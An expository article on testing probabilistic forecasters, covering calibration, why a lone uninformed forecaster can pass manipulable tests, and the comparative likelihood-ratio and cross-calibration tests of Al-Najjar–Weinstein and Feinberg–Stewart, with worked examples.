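# Testing rival forecasters against each other: comparative and cross-calibration tests

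## Why a forecaster tested alone can fake knowledge

Expert testing, a field on the border of statistics and game theory, studies how someone who knows nothing about a process can judge from a record of forecasts and outcomes whether a forecaster knows anything about it. This is difficult because the forecasts are probabilities. If a forecaster gives rain a 25% chance, neither rain nor a dry day proves the forecast wrong. Only a long record can count against the forecaster, and a forecaster who knows how the tester will evaluate that record can choose forecasts to pass the test. Olszewski (2015) therefore describes the field as "strategic hypothesis testing" in the survey *Calibration and Expert Testing*.

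Most of the early results concern a forecaster tested alone, and they show that such a forecaster can fake knowledge. Two papers in the same 2008 issue of *Econometrica* responded by testing forecasters together. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *Comparative Testing of Experts*, compared the probabilities that two forecasters had assigned to the events that occurred. Feinberg and Stewart (2008), in *Testing Multiple Forecasters*, checked each forecaster's record in light of what the others had forecast. Both papers are hard to understand without the single-forecaster results.

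### The setting

In each period, say a day, an event such as rain either happens or does not. Before the outcome is known, all the forecasters simultaneously announce a probability for the event. Everyone then sees the outcome and all the forecasts, so the full history is public before the next day begins. With a single forecaster, the timing still matters because the weather may depend in any way on past forecasts, but not on the forecast for that same day.

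The tester starts with no view about the process that produces rain. The chance of rain might be the same every day, depend on last week's weather, or follow no known pattern. Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests*, justify this seemingly extreme assumption by pointing out that a tester who knew the days were independent, with one fixed chance of rain, could estimate that chance almost perfectly from the data and would not need a forecaster.

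An informed forecaster knows the true probability of the next outcome given everything that has happened so far. Feinberg and Stewart note that such a forecaster need not know the whole law of the process at the start, only each day's probability once the history up to that day is known. An uninformed forecaster does not know these probabilities and wants only to pass the test. This forecaster can use any strategy, including one that draws on past outcomes or randomizes.

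### Calibration

The most familiar test is calibration. Among the occasions when a forecaster says 40%, the event should happen about 40% of the time, and likewise for every other number the forecaster uses. Suppose that over twenty days a forecaster has used only two numbers:

| Forecast | Days | Days with rain | Observed frequency | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 10 | 4 | 40% | 0 points |
| 80% | 10 | 5 | 50% | 30 points |

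The 40% forecasts are fine and the 80% forecasts are not. To get a single score, take the gap for each forecast, weight it by the share of days on which the forecaster used it, and add up. Here that gives 0.15. In symbols, if the forecaster said $d$ on $n(d)$ of $T$ days, and it rained on a fraction $\bar a(d)$ of those, the calibration score is

$$K_T=\sum_d \frac{n(d)}{T}\,\bigl|\bar a(d)-d\bigr|.$$

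A forecaster is calibrated if this goes to zero as the record grows. (Many papers square the gaps, which makes no difference to who is calibrated in the long run.)

Rejecting an informed forecaster is a Type I error. The statistician Philip Dawid showed in 1982 that a forecaster who announces the true probabilities will, with probability one, be calibrated in the long run, whatever the process, so a long-run calibration test avoids this error. On a finite record, chance can make the observed frequencies differ from the forecasts, so a practical tester allows a margin wide enough to keep the probability of a Type I error below some small ε.

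A forecaster can be calibrated, however, and still know very little. Suppose it rains every other day. One forecaster says 100% before each wet day and 0% before each dry one, and another says 50% every day. Both can have a perfect calibration score, as Foster and Hart (2023) show with this example. Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, add a third forecaster, who says 90% before each wet day and 10% before each dry one. This forecaster conveys far more than the one who always says 50%, but is the only one of the three who is not calibrated.

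### Passing by tossing coins

A weak test might still be useful if a forecaster needed some knowledge to pass it, but many tests are manipulable, meaning that an uninformed forecaster can pass them with high probability whatever outcomes occur. This probability comes only from the forecaster's own coin tosses and doesn't depend on any assumption about the weather.

A forecaster can pass some tests without randomizing, such as one that only compares the average forecast over the whole record with the overall frequency of rain. Olszewski and Sandroni show how. The forecaster keeps a running total of forecasts minus outcomes, counting rain as 1 and a dry day as 0, and forecasts 50% when the total is zero, 100% when it is negative and 0% when it is positive. The first day moves the total to plus or minus one half, and each later day either leaves it unchanged or flips its sign. After 100 days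 the average forecast is therefore within half a percentage point of the frequency of rain.

No fixed recipe of this kind is guaranteed to pass the calibration test. Suppose it rains exactly when the forecast is below 50%. Each forecast is then wrong by at least 50 percentage points, and the score never falls below 0.5. *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics* (2022) presents this problem alongside a solution, which is for the forecaster to randomise. For example, the forecaster could announce 30% with probability one half and 60% otherwise. Even if the weather depends on every past forecast, it cannot depend on a random draw that has not happened yet.

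Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, proved that a forecaster who randomises can make the stated probabilities match the observed frequencies as closely as desired, on every sequence of outcomes, without knowing what produces it. According to Hart (2022), in *Calibrated Forecasts*, the technical report came out in 1991 and was desk-rejected many times on the ground that the result "cannot be true", before a journal published it in 1998.

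### The minimax argument

Hart found a short proof in 1995, and most later work uses the same idea. The proof treats forecasting as a game between the forecaster and Nature, the usual name for whatever produces the outcomes. The game lasts a fixed number of days $T$, and the forecaster can use only $N$ evenly spaced forecasts, such as 5%, 15%, and so on up to 95% when $N=10$. The forecaster tries to minimize the final calibration score, while Nature tries to maximize it. A pure strategy is a plan for what to do after every possible history, and a mixed strategy is a lottery over such plans.

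Suppose first that Nature has to reveal its mixed strategy before play starts, but not the outcome of the lottery. The forecaster is then in effect informed, and their problem is easy. After each history, they work out the chance of rain that Nature's strategy implies, round it to the nearest permitted number, and announce the result.

Rounding and chance variation keep their score above zero. Rounding adds at most $1/(2N)$. Chance variation around the true probabilities adds, on average, at most $\tfrac12\sqrt{N/T}$, which grows with $N$ because the same $T$ days are split among more forecasts. If $T=N^3$, this second term is also $1/(2N)$, so the expected score is at most $1/N$. So 1,000 days are enough for an expected score of at most 0.1 (with $N=10$), and a million days are enough for 0.01 (with $N=100$).

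For every mixed strategy of Nature, then, some forecasting strategy does well. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 implies that a single mixed strategy for the forecaster does equally well against every strategy of Nature, and so against every sequence of outcomes. In ordinary logic this inference would be a fallacy. As Hart remarks, every child has a mother, but there is no mother of all children. The inference is valid here because each side has finitely many pure strategies and both may randomise. It can fail when there are infinitely many pure strategies. If two players each name a whole number and the higher one wins, every number has a winning reply, but no way of choosing a number, even at random, is good against all of them.

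The argument shows that a strategy exists without specifying it, but explicit procedures are also available, so someone who wanted to fake knowledge could run one. The resulting forecasts would be calibrated, meaning that they would look consistent with past outcomes. Foster and Vohra's 2011 survey distinguishes this from a stronger property called merging, where a forecaster can expect the predictions to be consistent with what happens next.

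### Harder tests do not help

The obvious response is to check calibration on more subsets of days. Suppose the weather repeats the cycle dry, dry, wet, wet, and the forecaster gives a 50% chance of rain every day. The forecaster is calibrated overall, and also on odd days and even days separately. But it always rains after two dry days, so a tester who checked just the days that follow two dry days would see the failure. The tester could add that check, then others, and hope that a long enough list would catch any forecaster who is faking knowledge.

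Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Vohra proved in 2003 that a single randomized forecasting scheme can pass any countable list of calibration checks on every sequence of outcomes. The list can include every rule that a computer program could use to choose which days to check.

Olszewski and Sandroni proved a more general result, which covers any test with two properties. The test seldom rejects an informed forecaster, whatever the true process, and it bases any rejection only on the outcomes so far and the forecasts made along the way. Suppose such a test passes every informed forecaster with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. Then for any $\delta>0$, an uninformed forecaster has a random strategy that passes with probability at least $1-\varepsilon-\delta$ on every sequence of outcomes. For example, if the test guarantees an informed forecaster a 95% chance of passing, an uninformed one can guarantee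 a 94.9% chance.

The proof is Hart's game with "passes the test" in place of "has a low score". Any lottery Nature uses to choose the outcomes is a probability law, and a forecaster who knew it could announce its probabilities. By the first property, the forecaster would then pass with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. So the forecaster has a good reply to every mixed strategy of Nature, and a minimax theorem implies that a single strategy works against all of them.

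Without a last day, the number of strategies is infinite and von Neumann's theorem no longer applies. Olszewski and Sandroni instead use a later minimax theorem by Ky Fan. It needs a kind of continuity, which they get by requiring that any rejection happen at some finite date. Shmaya (2008), in *Many inspections are manipulable*, removed that requirement for forecasts made one period at a time. The tester may now wait for the entire infinite record before deciding, and the test need only be a Borel function, a very broad class that includes calibration and its variants. Shmaya also constructed a test outside this class that no uninformed forecaster can manipulate, but it relies on the axiom of choice and nobody could run it.

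### What the result depends on

Several assumptions behind the impossibility theorem are open to challenge. One is that the forecaster knows the test. Picking a test at random does not help the tester if the forecaster knows the odds, because a lottery over tests is itself a test. If the forecaster does not know the odds either, passing is no longer guaranteed. Olszewski and Sandroni show that no strategy passes all the eligible tests at once.

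Another reason a forecaster tested alone can fake knowledge is that the tester sees only the forecasts for days that actually occurred. Eddie Dekel and Yossi Feinberg showed in 2006 that if the forecaster must hand over a complete theory at the start, with a forecast for every possible history, there are tests that pass the true theory and that an uninformed forecaster cannot manipulate. Few forecasters offer such a theory, and a forecaster who claims to know each day's probability only when that day comes cannot provide one.

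The tester can also rule out some processes in advance. In *Testing Theories with Learnable and Predictive Representations*, Al-Najjar, Sandroni and colleagues (2012) require a theory that a forecaster could learn from data, and ask for a date by which the forecaster will have learned enough to make a sharp prediction about future frequencies. Their test passes informed forecasters and resists manipulation, but it makes a Type I error by rejecting anyone whose correct theory falls outside the permitted class. Some restrictions don't help. If the tester knows only that the daily chance of rain lies between 20% and 80%, an uninformed forecaster can still pass. Knowing that the chance is never near 50% is more useful. If the true process is equally likely to be one with a 10% chance or one with a 90% chance, a forecaster who averages the two has to announce 50%, which the tester has already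 excluded.

Computing power may be the most practical limit on faking knowledge. Lance Fortnow and Rakesh Vohra devised a quick test that an uninformed forecaster can pass only by factoring large numbers, which no known method does efficiently on ordinary computers. The minimax theorem guarantees that a passing strategy exists, but not that anybody could compute it in time.

Scoring forecasts instead of passing or failing them does not solve the problem either, because a tester who does not know the process behind the weather cannot say what a good score would be. The Brier score, the average squared distance between forecast and outcome, does separate the two calibrated forecasters in the alternating weather. It is 0 for the one who says 100% and 0%, and 0.25 for the one who always says 50%. The score is the sum of a calibration part and a "refinement" part, which depends on how well the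 forecasts sort wet days from dry ones (Foster and Hart 2026, *Proper Calibeating*). But if rain came by the toss of a fair coin, even an informed forecaster could expect no better than 0.25. Foster and Vohra conclude that such scores are useful for comparing two forecasters but not for judging one.

That suggests bringing in a second forecaster. If the second is informed, the minimax argument fails. Al-Najjar and Weinstein explain that the lottery over laws can no longer be treated as a single law when a rival knows which law Nature has drawn. Even a tester who doesn't know who is informed can compare the two forecasts. Feinberg and Stewart's cross-calibration test checks frequencies separately for each combination of forecasts. They imagine days on which A says 40% and B says 30%. The event's frequency on those days can't be both, so if such days keep coming, at least one forecaster must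 turn out wrong on them, even if each could have passed alone. Can a tester who knows nothing about the process use this to tell which forecaster, if either, is informed?

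## Comparing two forecasters by the probability each gave to what happened

If the tester can assume that one of two forecasters is informed, a test can nearly always identify which one. Al-Najjar and Weinstein use a rule that anyone with a record of the forecasts and outcomes could apply. For each day, the tester looks up the probability that each forecaster gave to what actually happened. If a forecaster said there was a 70% chance of rain, that probability is 0.7 if it rained and 0.3 if it stayed dry. The tester multiplies each forecaster's probabilities over the whole record and picks the forecaster with the larger product, or declares a tie if the products are equal.

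### The calculation

Suppose A says 70% every day and B says 50%, and the first five days are wet, dry, wet, wet and dry.

| Day | Outcome | A gave it | B gave it | A's product | B's product | A's product ÷ B's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wet | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.40 |
| 2 | Dry | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.84 |
| 3 | Wet | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.147 | 0.125 | 1.18 |
| 4 | Wet | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.1029 | 0.0625 | 1.65 |
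| 5 | Dry | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.03087 | 0.03125 | 0.99 |

Each product is the probability that the forecaster gave to the whole sequence so far. Both products shrink quickly, since any particular sequence of wet and dry days is unlikely, so the tester looks at the likelihood ratio in the last column. Each wet day multiplies the ratio by 0.7/0.5 = 1.4, and each dry day multiplies it by 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. The lead changes three times in five days, and B finishes ahead by about 1%. A near tie is expected because it rained on 60% of the days, which is halfway between the two forecasts.

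Feinberg and Stewart describe the same rule as Bayesian updating. The tester starts out thinking that A and B are equally likely to be the informed one and revises those odds as the outcomes come in, so the likelihood ratio is the current odds on A. After day four the odds are 1.65 to 1, a 62% probability that A is informed. The tester still has no view about the weather, because the prior concerns only which forecaster to believe.

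The calculation uses only the forecasts that A and B announced, so neither has to provide a complete theory at the start. If a forecaster gives rain a 0% chance and it rains, their product becomes zero and stays there, however well they forecast afterward.

Statisticians have long used likelihood ratios to choose between two hypotheses. According to the Neyman–Pearson lemma, among all tests with a given probability of wrongly rejecting one hypothesis, comparing the ratio with a threshold gives the best chance of rejecting that hypothesis when the other is true. But a statistician who wants to guarantee particular error rates must know in full what both hypotheses predict. Kavaler and Smorodinsky (2017), in *On comparison of expert*, point out that a tester comparing forecasters doesn't need this knowledge. The tester need only see the forecasts as they arrive, even though each may depend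 on past outcomes and on what the other forecaster said earlier.

### How fast the odds grow

It is easier to follow a long record by adding logarithms than by multiplying probabilities. (The sum of the logarithms is the forecaster's total logarithmic score, so the rule picks whoever has the better score.) Suppose that the true chance of rain is 70% every day, so A is informed. The logarithm of A's lead then changes each day by an average of

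$$0.7\ln\frac{0.7}{0.5}+0.3\ln\frac{0.3}{0.5}=0.7(0.3365)+0.3(-0.5108)\approx 0.082.$$

For odds of 100 to 1, the total has to reach $\ln 100\approx 4.605$. At 0.0823 a day, that takes about 56 days on average.

Luck can speed this up or slow it down a lot. On average, about 39 of 56 days will be wet, but there is about a 5% chance that 33 or fewer will be, which would put B ahead.

Now let the truth and A's forecast be 60%, with B still at 50%. The average daily gain is

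$$0.6\ln\frac{0.6}{0.5}+0.4\ln\frac{0.4}{0.5}=0.6(0.1823)+0.4(-0.2231)\approx 0.020,$$

and odds of 100 to 1 take about 229 days. Halving the gap between the forecasts has quadrupled the time. For forecasts near 50%, the daily gain is roughly twice the square of the gap, so a rival who is wrong by only one percentage point loses about 0.0002 a day. It would take some 23,000 days, or 63 years, to build up odds of 100 to 1 against that rival.

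On average, any forecast that differs from the true probabilities does worse than they do in this comparison. But no fixed number of days is enough to distinguish an informed forecaster from every uninformed one, because an uninformed forecaster's probabilities may happen to be arbitrarily close to the true ones.

### What the theorem guarantees

Al-Najjar and Weinstein deal with this by not requiring the test to pick the informed forecaster when the rival is nearly right. For a small number ε, say 0.05, they prove that there is a whole number $K$ such that, with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, either the tester picks the informed forecaster or the rival's forecasts were within ε of the true probabilities on all but at most $K$ of the $n$ days in the record. $K$ depends only on ε, so the same $K$ works for any true law of the process, any strategy the uninformed rival uses and any $n$.

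The abstract states that the test can "always identify" the informed expert. This is too strong, because the result has an exception for a rival who is close to the truth.

The theorem is useful because $K$ is fixed before the process and the rival are chosen. The same $K$ works for constant weather, for weather that depends on last month's, and for weather with no pattern at all, so a tester who knows nothing about the process still knows how long to wait. It would be much easier to prove only that the informed forecaster eventually pulls ahead for each process and each rival, but that would give the tester no such limit. Feinberg and Stewart single out this uniform bound as a difference from their own test, where the time required is finite but may have no common limit.

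The $K$ exceptional days can fall anywhere in the record, so a rival might be right for years and then badly wrong for a while. But since $K$ does not grow with $n$, a rival who avoids defeat over a long record must be close to the truth on nearly every day.

The theorem doesn't rule out a win for the rival. Suppose the chance of rain is 90% on the first day and 100% on every later day. The informed forecaster announces these probabilities, while the rival says 100% every day. If it rains on the first day, the rival's product is 1 and the informed forecaster's is 0.9, and neither changes afterwards. So the tester picks the rival with probability 90%, however long the record. The theorem allows this because the rival's forecast was wrong on only one day. *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts* (Kavaler and Smorodinsky, 2019) uses a similar case, with a smaller chance of rain on the first day, to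 argue that the rule's errors can be arbitrarily large. It proposes a graded verdict instead. When the ratio is high but finite, this verdict ranks one forecaster above the other without naming a winner.

The theorem also assumes that one of the forecasters is informed. In an example from the same paper, a fair coin toss determines whether it rains each day, and the two forecasters always give rain a 60% and a 10% chance. Both are wrong, but the product rule favours the one who says 60%, and the odds reach 100 to 1 in about nine days, on average.

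### Why the rival falls behind

The proof tracks the ratio $R$, the rival's product divided by the informed forecaster's product. $R$ starts at 1, and the rival is ahead whenever $R$ is above 1.

Let $p$ be the true chance of rain today, which is also the informed forecast, and let $q$ be the rival's forecast. Rain multiplies $R$ by $q/p$, and a dry day multiplies it by $(1-q)/(1-p)$. The average multiplier is

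$$p\cdot\frac{q}{p}+(1-p)\cdot\frac{1-q}{1-p}=q+(1-q)=1.$$

So the expected value of $R$ tomorrow equals its value today, whatever the rival announces. Probabilists call such a process a martingale, or a supermartingale if the expected value may also fall. It can fall here when the true chance is 0% or 100%. For instance, if rain is certain and the rival says 80%, $R$ drops to 80% of its previous value.

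$R$ is like the money of a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets on the weather at fair odds. No betting system makes a profit on average, so the gambler has at most a 1% chance of ever holding 100 dollars. A higher chance would push the average above one dollar. Likewise, the rival has at most a 1% chance of ever leading by 100 to 1, even if the rival randomises or uses the informed forecaster's past forecasts.

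That limits how far ahead a rival can get, but $R$ might still hover around 1 forever. It does so only if the two forecasters agree on almost every day, because a martingale of this kind tends to shrink when it keeps moving. Take the first example again, with a true chance of 70% and a rival who says 50%. Each wet day multiplies $R$ by 5/7 and each dry day by 5/3. In ten typical days, seven wet and three dry, $R$ falls to

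$$\left(\tfrac57\right)^7\left(\tfrac53\right)^3\approx 0.44.$$

The average stays at 1 because a few unusually dry sequences make $R$ very large, while along most sequences it heads for zero.

Drew Fudenberg and David Levine, studying how players build reputations in repeated games, proved in 1992 that there is a common limit on how long this takes. They called a supermartingale active if, in every period, it has a probability greater than some fixed ψ > 0 of changing by more than a proportion ψ. For each ψ, there is a fixed period by which every active supermartingale that starts at 1 has, with high probability, dropped below a chosen positive level for good. That period depends only on ψ, the level and the probability required.

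$R$ itself need not be active, since it does not change on days when the forecasters agree. To prove a version of the theorem for their graded verdict, Kavaler and Smorodinsky therefore look at $R$ only on days when the two forecasts differ appreciably or when $R$ has risen by a set proportion since they last looked. Without the days that meet only the second condition, a rival could recover through many small gains that never appeared in the thinned-out record.

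$R$ changes whenever the two forecasts differ. If they differ by ten percentage points, the proportional change in $R$ is 0.1 divided by the true probability of whatever happened, so it is at least 10% whatever the weather. The thinned-out process is therefore active, and Fudenberg and Levine's bound gives $K$. Once the rival has been wrong by ε on more than $K$ days, $R$ is very likely to be close to zero and to stay there, so a longer record is unlikely to reverse the verdict.

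### A number for K

The theorem says that $K$ exists but not how large it is. For a yes-or-no event such as rain, one can get a figure by following the square root of $R$. Its average multiplier on a given day is

$$\sqrt{pq}+\sqrt{(1-p)(1-q)}\;\le\;\sqrt{1-(p-q)^2}.$$

For example, when $p=0.7$ and $q=0.5$, the left side is 0.979 and the right side is 0.980. So $\sqrt R$ never rises on average, and whenever the forecasts differ, it falls on average by an amount that depends on the gap between them.

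If the gap has been at least $d$ on $N$ days, these falls accumulate. The rival can then be level or ahead only if $\sqrt R$ is at least 1, and by the gambler's argument the probability of this is at most $(1-d^2)^{N/2}$. The table gives the number of days of disagreement needed to bring this bound below 5%.

| Gap between rival and truth | Days of disagreement needed |
|---|---|
| 5 points or more | 2,394 |
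| 10 points or more | 597 |
| 20 points or more | 147 |
| 40 points or more | 35 |

For a gap of ten points and a 5% chance of error, $K$ can be 596. These worst-case figures hold for any process and any rival. In the example with a constant 20-point gap, 56 days were already enough to reduce the rival's chance of being ahead to about 5%.

### Why a lottery over laws no longer protects the rival

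In the minimax argument, the forecaster responds to a lottery over laws by averaging the laws. An example shows why this works when the forecaster is tested alone but fails against an informed rival.

Suppose that Nature tosses a fair coin for each day in advance. Heads makes the chance of rain 90% on that day, and tails makes it 10%. Each full list of heads and tails is a different law, so this is a lottery over laws. For anyone who has not seen the coins, the chance of rain on any day is

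$$\tfrac12(0.9)+\tfrac12(0.1)=0.5,$$

whatever happened before. The weather looks exactly as it would if Nature had used no coins and simply made rain a 50% chance every day. A lone forecaster who says 50% is then announcing the true probabilities of a perfectly good law, and no record of outcomes could show that there was anything more to know. Al-Najjar and Weinstein trace the paradox of the ignorant expert to this. With one forecaster, a lottery over laws always reduces to a single law, and so there is no meaningful sense in which Nature can randomise over laws at all.

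Now add a forecaster who has seen the coins and says 90% or 10% accordingly. The one who always says 50% is still perfectly calibrated, but on each day the informed forecaster's log lead grows by an average of

$$0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.5}+0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.5}\approx 0.368.$$

The odds reach 100 to 1 in about 13 days. Forecasting the average of the two laws is no longer enough, because the tester compares those forecasts with the forecasts of someone who knows which law Nature drew.

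A cleverer strategy would not save the rival here. Any number the rival announces is at least 40 points away from at least one of 10% and 90%, and the coin, which the rival cannot see, makes that the true probability at least half the time. Over 100 days, the rival will be wrong by 40 points or more on at least 35 days, with a probability above 99.9%. According to the table, that is enough for the tester to pick the informed forecaster after 100 days with a probability of at least 95%, averaged over all the lists of coin tosses.

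If a strategy loses that often on average, it must lose at least that often against some particular law. So nobody can manipulate the comparison, in the sense that for each strategy an uninformed rival might adopt, some true law makes the rival likely to lose. Feinberg and Stewart regard this as a limitation, since the result guarantees only one such law per strategy and they wanted a guarantee covering most laws. In the coin example there are many such laws, because a strategy that wins at most 5% of the time on average can have at least an even chance of winning on no more than a tenth of the lists. But the lists are a special family of laws, and the true law may not be one of them.

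### Copying the informed forecaster

The rival is at a disadvantage in the coin example because each day's probability is new. When the probability stays the same from one day to the next, the rival can copy the informed forecaster's forecast from the day before, since all past forecasts are public.

Suppose the chance of rain is 70% every day. The informed forecaster always says 70%, while the rival says 50% on the first day and copies the informed forecaster after that. Their forecasts are identical from the second day on, so the likelihood ratio stays fixed after the first. It favors the informed forecaster by 1.4 to 1 if the first day was wet, and the rival by 1.67 to 1 if it was dry. The tester therefore picks the rival with probability 30%. Even when the tester picks correctly, the odds correspond to a probability of only 58%. No other test based on the same record could do much better,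 because the forecasters disagreed only on the first day.

A bolder copier can win more than half the time. Suppose that the rival again says 50% on the first day. If it is dry, the rival is ahead and copies from then on. If it is wet, the rival is slightly behind, but it has now seen the 70% forecast and can gamble by saying 99% on the second day. If the second day is also wet, the rival's product is 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.495, against 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 for the informed forecaster. The rival is then ahead by 1% and can copy from the third day on. The chance of a dry first day is 30% and the chance of two wet days is 49%, so the tester picks the uninformed forecaster with probability 79%.

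This strategy risks a large loss for a good chance of a small gain. It doesn't contradict the theorem, because the rival was far from the truth on only two days, but it does show that a narrow lead is weak evidence of which forecaster is informed. A tester who waits until the ratio reaches 20 to 1 before naming a winner has at most a 5% chance of naming the uninformed forecaster, but will never reach a verdict on someone who copies the other's forecasts from the second day on.

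Copying yesterday's forecast works only if that forecast is still good today. In the daily coin-toss example, copying is worse than always forecasting 50%, because the copied forecast is wrong by 80 points on half the days. The odds against the copier reach 100 to 1 in a little over five days on average. If the true chance instead drifts by a point a day around 50%, the copier is always off by one point, and detecting that error takes the 63 years calculated above.

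A tester could stop the copying by keeping the forecasts sealed, but the rival could still learn from the weather. Kavaler and Smorodinsky think a tester should allow for such learning. A forecaster who knows that the chance of rain is constant, but not what it is, will start badly and become accurate as data accumulate, so a tester who decides early may dismiss someone with the right model.

The product rule distinguishes such a learner from a forecaster who knew the chance all along, but slowly. Suppose the learner uses Laplace's rule, which forecasts $(k+1)/(n+2)$ after $k$ wet days out of $n$. After 100 days, 70 of them wet, the product for a forecaster who said 70% throughout is about 8.8 times the learner's. After 10,000 days, 7,000 of them wet, it is about 87 times the learner's. By then the learner's forecast is within a hundredth of a percentage point of the true chance, so a tester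 who only wants to know whether to carry an umbrella could follow either forecaster.

Fast learning causes a related difficulty for the likelihood test in *Nonmanipulable Bayesian Testing* (Stewart, 2009), where the tester starts with beliefs about the process. The test separates informed from uninformed experts with high probability, as judged by those beliefs. But it rejects informed experts on processes where the tester could quickly learn the true probabilities just by updating those beliefs.

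## Checking each forecaster's record given what the others said

The product rule nearly always ranks one forecaster ahead of the other, even when both forecast badly. Feinberg and Stewart's cross-calibration test instead passes or fails each forecaster separately, so all, some or none may pass. It applies the ordinary calibration test separately to each combination of forecasts, such as the days on which A said 40% and B said 30%.

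### Running the test

The tester first divides the range from 0% to 100% into $n$ equal intervals, where $n$ is greater than 4. With $n=5$, these are 0–20%, 20–40%, 40–60%, 60–80% and 80–100%. Each day, every forecaster names one of the intervals. An informed forecaster names the one that contains the true probability, or the lower of the two if the probability falls on a boundary. If forecasters gave exact numbers instead, such as 40.1% one day and 40.2% the next, the tester might never see the same pair of forecasts twice and would have no frequency to check.

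Next, the tester sorts the days by forecast profile, the combination of intervals that the forecasters named that day. Two forecasters and five intervals make 25 possible profiles. For each profile, the tester calculates the share of days on which it rained. A forecaster passes if, for every profile that recurs forever, this share ends up inside the interval that the forecaster named.

In symbols, number the intervals from 1 to $n$, so that interval $k$ runs from $(k-1)/n$ to $k/n$ and has its midpoint at $(2k-1)/2n$. With $M$ forecasters, a profile is a list $l=(l^1,\dots,l^M)$ of the intervals they named. Let $\nu^l_T$ be the number of days with profile $l$ up to day $T$, and $f^l_T$ the fraction of those days that were wet. Forecaster $j$ passes if

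$$\limsup_{T\to\infty}\left|f^l_T-\frac{2l^j-1}{2n}\right|\le\frac{1}{2n}\qquad\text{for every } l \text{ with } \nu^l_T\to\infty.$$

The left side is the distance between the frequency and the midpoint of the forecaster's interval, and the right side is half the interval's width. The "lim sup" is the largest value to which this distance keeps returning. The frequency therefore doesn't have to converge. A forecaster who said 60–80% will pass even if the frequency moves between 61% and 79% forever.

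With a single forecaster, this is the ordinary calibration test. With several, anyone who passes is also calibrated in the ordinary sense, because the overall frequency for a forecaster's interval is an average of the frequencies in the profiles that include it. If those frequencies are all between 60% and 80%, so is their average. The reverse doesn't hold, so the new test can reject forecasters who pass the ordinary one.

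The same procedure works for events with more than two outcomes. Strähl and Ziegel later developed statistical tests based on this idea in *Cross-calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2015) and applied them to the Bank of England's inflation forecasts.

### Calibrated alone, rejected in company

Suppose the chance of rain is 70% on 500 days out of 1,000 and 30% on the other 500, in an order that only A can foresee. A says 60–80% on the 70% days and 20–40% on the 30% days. B cannot tell which days are which and says 50% every day, which counts as 40–60%. Suppose also that it rains exactly as often as the chances imply, on 350 of the 70% days and 150 of the 30% days.

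B does well when tested alone, because it rained on 500 of the 1,000 days and 50% is in the middle of B's interval. But A's forecasts split those days into two profiles.

| A said | B said | Days | Wet days | Frequency | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–80% | 40–60% | 500 | 350 | 70% | Inside | Outside |
| 20–40% | 40–60% | 500 | 150 | 30% | Inside | Outside |

A is right in both profiles and B is wrong in both. B is unlikely to pass by luck, because the frequency over 500 days has a standard deviation of about two percentage points, and a fall from 70% to B's upper limit of 60% would be nearly five standard deviations. The test applies to an endless record, so these 1,000 days stand for the start of a pattern that continues forever.

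Randomizing doesn't help B here. Suppose B tosses a coin each day and says 60–80% on heads and 20–40% on tails. There are now four profiles with about 250 days in each. B's coin has no effect on the weather, so when A says 60–80% and B says 20–40%, the chance of rain is still 70% and B fails in that profile. B also fails when A says 20–40% and B says 60–80%. A lone forecaster who randomizes cleverly can pass because each of their forecasts covers a mixture of days, and only the average over the mixture has to be right. Here A's forecasts split the mixture, so B has to be right on average within each part.

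### Why an informed forecaster passes

Feinberg and Stewart prove in Proposition 1 that an informed forecaster passes with probability one, whatever the true law of the weather and whatever the other forecasters do. The test therefore has no Type I error. They describe the proof as a minor modification of the one in Dawid's 1982 paper, *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*.

Take a single profile, such as 60–80% from A and 40–60% from B. For each day with this profile, count rain as 1 and a dry day as 0, and subtract the true chance of rain. If the chance is 70%, the result is 0.3 on a wet day and −0.7 on a dry one, and the average is

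$$0.7(0.3)+0.3(-0.7)=0.$$

The difference between each day's outcome (1 for rain, 0 for no rain) and the true chance of rain has an expected value of zero given everything that has happened so far, even if that chance changes from day to day. A version of the law of large numbers then implies that, if the profile keeps recurring, the running average of these differences tends to zero. So the frequency of rain in the profile approaches the average of the true chances on those days. Since A is informed, each of those chances is between 60% and 80%, and so is their average. The number of profiles is finite, so with probability one A passes in all of them.

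The other forecasters affect only which days fall into which profile. They can use past weather, A's past forecasts and coin tosses, but none of these adds to what A knows about whether it will rain today.

The result would not hold if B could announce a forecast after seeing the weather. B could say 80–100% on every wet day and 0–20% on every dry one. The frequency of rain in each profile would then be either 100% or 0%, and A would fail despite knowing the chance of rain exactly. A radar picture that only B could see would cause a milder version of the same problem. Feinberg and Stewart's model excludes both cases, because all forecasters announce at the same time and an uninformed forecaster sees only past outcomes and forecasts. In practice, a good forecaster can fail when tested alongside a better one.

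### Two forecasters who pass must come to agree

If A and B name intervals that don't touch, such as 60–80% and 20–40%, on infinitely many days, at least one such pair of intervals must recur forever, because there are only finitely many pairs. At least one forecaster fails on the days when that pair occurs. So if both forecasters pass, there must be a day after which they always name the same interval or neighboring ones. Feinberg and Stewart call such forecasts "close".

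A forecaster can be close to another every day and still fail, as B did in the example with 1,000 days, where B's 40–60% touches both of A's intervals. Neighboring forecasts can both pass only if the frequency approaches their common boundary. For instance, if the true chance is always exactly 60%, A passes by saying 40–60%, and a rival who says 60–80% passes too. Closeness also means little if the intervals are very wide. With only three intervals, the middle one touches both of the others, so a forecaster who always named it would be close to the truth whatever it was.

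The idea that good forecasters must agree is older than the cross-calibration test. Dawid (1985), in *Calibration-Based Empirical Probability*, proved that two sequences of forecasts must agree in the long run if both meet a strict criterion of calibration. The forecasts must be calibrated overall and also on any subset of days chosen by a rule that uses only what is known before each day's outcome. Ordinary calibration doesn't guarantee agreement. If it rains every other day, a forecaster who always says 50% and one who says 100% before each rainy day and 0% before each dry day are both calibrated, but they never agree.

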